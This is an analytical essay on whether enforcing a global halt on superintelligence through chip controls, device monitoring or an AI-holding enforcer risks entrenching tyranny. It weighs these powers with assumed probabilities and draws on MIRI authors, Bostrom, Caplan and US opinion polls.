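Device monitoring is more useful against a ruler's own people because revolts and military plots need communication. But it isn't enough by itself, because it can't guarantee that anyone will shoot the opponents it finds. With its informers, the Stasi could find many of the East German government's opponents, but the government fell soon after the security forces held back from using force against about 70,000 demonstrators in Leipzig in October 1989.

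Exclusive control of advanced AI therefore seems the most dangerous of these powers, because the AI could replace people who might refuse orders. It would also make device monitoring far more effective, because software could read what informers used to miss.

Several things would still have to go wrong for the enforcement system to entrench a tyranny. *Stable totalitarianism* argues that a lasting regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. It ranks the problem somewhat below the most pressing ones because the path involves several unlikely steps. If there were three independent steps with a 20% chance each, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. But the steps aren't independent, because an enforcer with exclusive AI and access to everyone's devices would find each of them easier.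 If each had a 60% chance, the chance of all three would be about 22%.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse their agreement, but they argue that authoritarianism is far more likely without one. In that case, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If it did what its makers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, and few mechanisms could stop them from making their power permanent. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first, and that multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse of the agreement. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications.

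This reply is partly right, because comparing the agreement with today's politics is a mistake if today's politics won't survive superintelligence. But the things the reply compares aren't quite equivalent.

It compares an agreement that works with a race that has almost no rules. A fairer comparison would also include an agreement that somebody captures, and development under strict public oversight.

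The reply also depends on superintelligence obeying its makers, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely. Suppose that without an agreement there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 10% chance that it then obeys them, and a 30% chance that they then use it to take power permanently. The chance of this kind of tyranny is only 2.4%, because in most cases where somebody builds superintelligence, nobody controls it. If the chance of obedience is 70% instead, the risk of tyranny rises to about 17%. The reply is therefore strongest for readers who think that controlling AI is fairly easy, and they have the least reason to fear extinction. For people who share MIRI's pessimism, the argument for a halt rests almost entirely on the risk of extinction.

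Finally, a halt postpones the concentration of power rather than preventing it. Somebody may still build superintelligence after 30 years of monitored chips and researchers. Whether that is safer than building it now depends on what people do with the time. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could require progress on power concentration before they lift the ban. That would help if the leaders making the decision weren't the ones benefiting from the delay.

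### Weighing the two dangers

Let *C* be the fall in the probability of catastrophe that enforcement brings, *T* the added probability of entrenched tyranny, and *s* the share of the world's future value that such a tyranny would destroy. If a catastrophe destroys everything, enforcement is worth its risk when *C* is greater than *T* × *s*. (This leaves out ordinary costs such as medicines that arrive late. If MIRI's reply is right, *T* could even be negative.)

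Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The next table uses that figure and the assumption that tyranny destroys 80% of the future's value. Its other numbers, given in percentage points, are also assumptions.

| System | *C* | *T* | *T* × *s* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +3.6 |
| Chip controls and device monitoring | 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
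| Both, with an enforcer that keeps advanced AI | 5.5 | 10.5 | 8.4 | −2.9 |

Chip controls with device monitoring pass the test because they do more good than harm. But their net benefit is much smaller than that of chip controls alone, because the monitoring adds one point of protection and four points of harm. A government therefore has to justify each power separately, since if it judged the package as a whole, it would accept monitoring that it should reject.

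The result depends heavily on how small a computer can be and still be dangerous. If anyone with a laptop could build a catastrophic system, chip controls might lower the risk of catastrophe by only one point, and device monitoring by another six. Monitoring would still add four points to the risk of tyranny, but it would now prevent more risk than it added. The speed of algorithmic progress therefore matters a great deal to civil liberties, because it affects how soon small computers could become dangerous.

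The value of *s* depends on a moral judgement as well as a forecast. A tyranny that fell after 50 years would do terrible harm but leave most of the future intact. Bostrom counts permanently blighting humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, and on that view *s* would be close to one. If life under the tyranny were bad enough, *s* could exceed one. Device monitoring in the original table would break even only at a much lower value, 20%.

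### How the risk grows with time

Somebody could capture the enforcement system in any year of a long halt. If the yearly chance of capture is *p*, the chance of at least one capture in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates in this table are again assumptions.

| Yearly chance of capture | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
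| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

A 0.5% chance of capture each year comes to about one in five over 50 years, although an official who heard only this year's figure might reasonably ignore it.

Not every capture would last. If a quarter of them became permanent, the 22% risk of capture would mean about a 5.5% risk of entrenched tyranny, or a loss of 4.4 points at an *s* of 80%. The yearly rate of capture could also fall as auditors and courts gained experience, or rise as surveillance improved and people forgot why the limits on it mattered.

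The danger of having no enforcement can build up in the same way. *The Time of Perils* (2025) takes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century and shows that the same risk in every century would compound to 84% over 1,000 years. A long halt is therefore easier to defend if the danger from AI stays high until people learn how to control it.

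The halt should end once another year would add more danger from capture than safety research would remove from superintelligence. With a 0.5% annual chance of capture, a one-in-four chance that it lasts and an *s* of 80%, each extra year adds 0.1 percentage points to the danger from capture. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research during the halt removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The first year of research then removes 0.5 points, so waiting is clearly right. The halt should end after about 32 years, or after about 18 if the annual chance of capture is 1%.

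Nobody knows these rates well enough to set a date from them. But they suggest that a halt without much safety research would be hard to justify for long, because the danger of capture would remain while the halt brought little benefit.

### What different people would accept

Some people would accept strong powers, including a world government or total surveillance, if nothing weaker could prevent a catastrophe. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that greater global coordination would help with most large existential risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The important exception is a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance, which would itself be an existential risk. The case for accepting that risk is strongest if catastrophe is otherwise very likely and a single violator could cause it.

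Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to solve coordination problems that could otherwise devastate civilisation. It doesn't support helping a government enforce whatever it likes, but a government can use the same cameras for either purpose.

A more moderate view would accept controls on chips and large data centres but refuse to monitor personal devices. Scher and colleagues' proposal is close to this, but its research ban and provisions for force go further. Anyone who wanted only chip controls would have to accept that the limit might fail once small computers were powerful enough. That might mean a shorter halt, with the time used for safety research and defences.

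Caplan is among those who think the remedy may be worse than the danger. In a later post on Econlib, he quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom will be used to justify such a government, and he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction.

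His estimate is a personal guess, and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. His conclusion also depends on how small he thinks the other dangers are. In the same post, he says that of all the threats covered in the book his chapter appears in, including AI, only nuclear war gives him pause. Someone who agrees with him about tyranny but puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% could still support chip controls. His warning is more convincing against device monitoring and a single world authority, which would remove the outside rivals that he thinks have kept totalitarian regimes from lasting.

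### What the public says

Most Americans want strong limits on AI. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations, and 16% opposed it. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% favoured an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe.

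Support for a ban depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to that ban by 66% to 21%. The institute argues for binding rules on AI and used an online panel that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

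In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question didn't specify how the switch would work or who would hold it. It could mean a company stopping its own model or a foreign official disabling a country's data centres, and voters might well feel differently about the two.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults, 78% of whom rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate monitoring systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any single institution. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that international scientific organisations came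 top when Americans were asked who should decide how advanced AI develops.

This gives some support to shared control, but not necessarily to sharing it with China. In the RAND survey, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six or higher. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for international coordination, but its question was about working with allies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

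These results are about limits on AI systems and the companies that build them, so they are weak evidence of whether people would let officials search their own computers to enforce the limits. November's votes against Flock street cameras suggest many would object once the monitoring reached their own streets.
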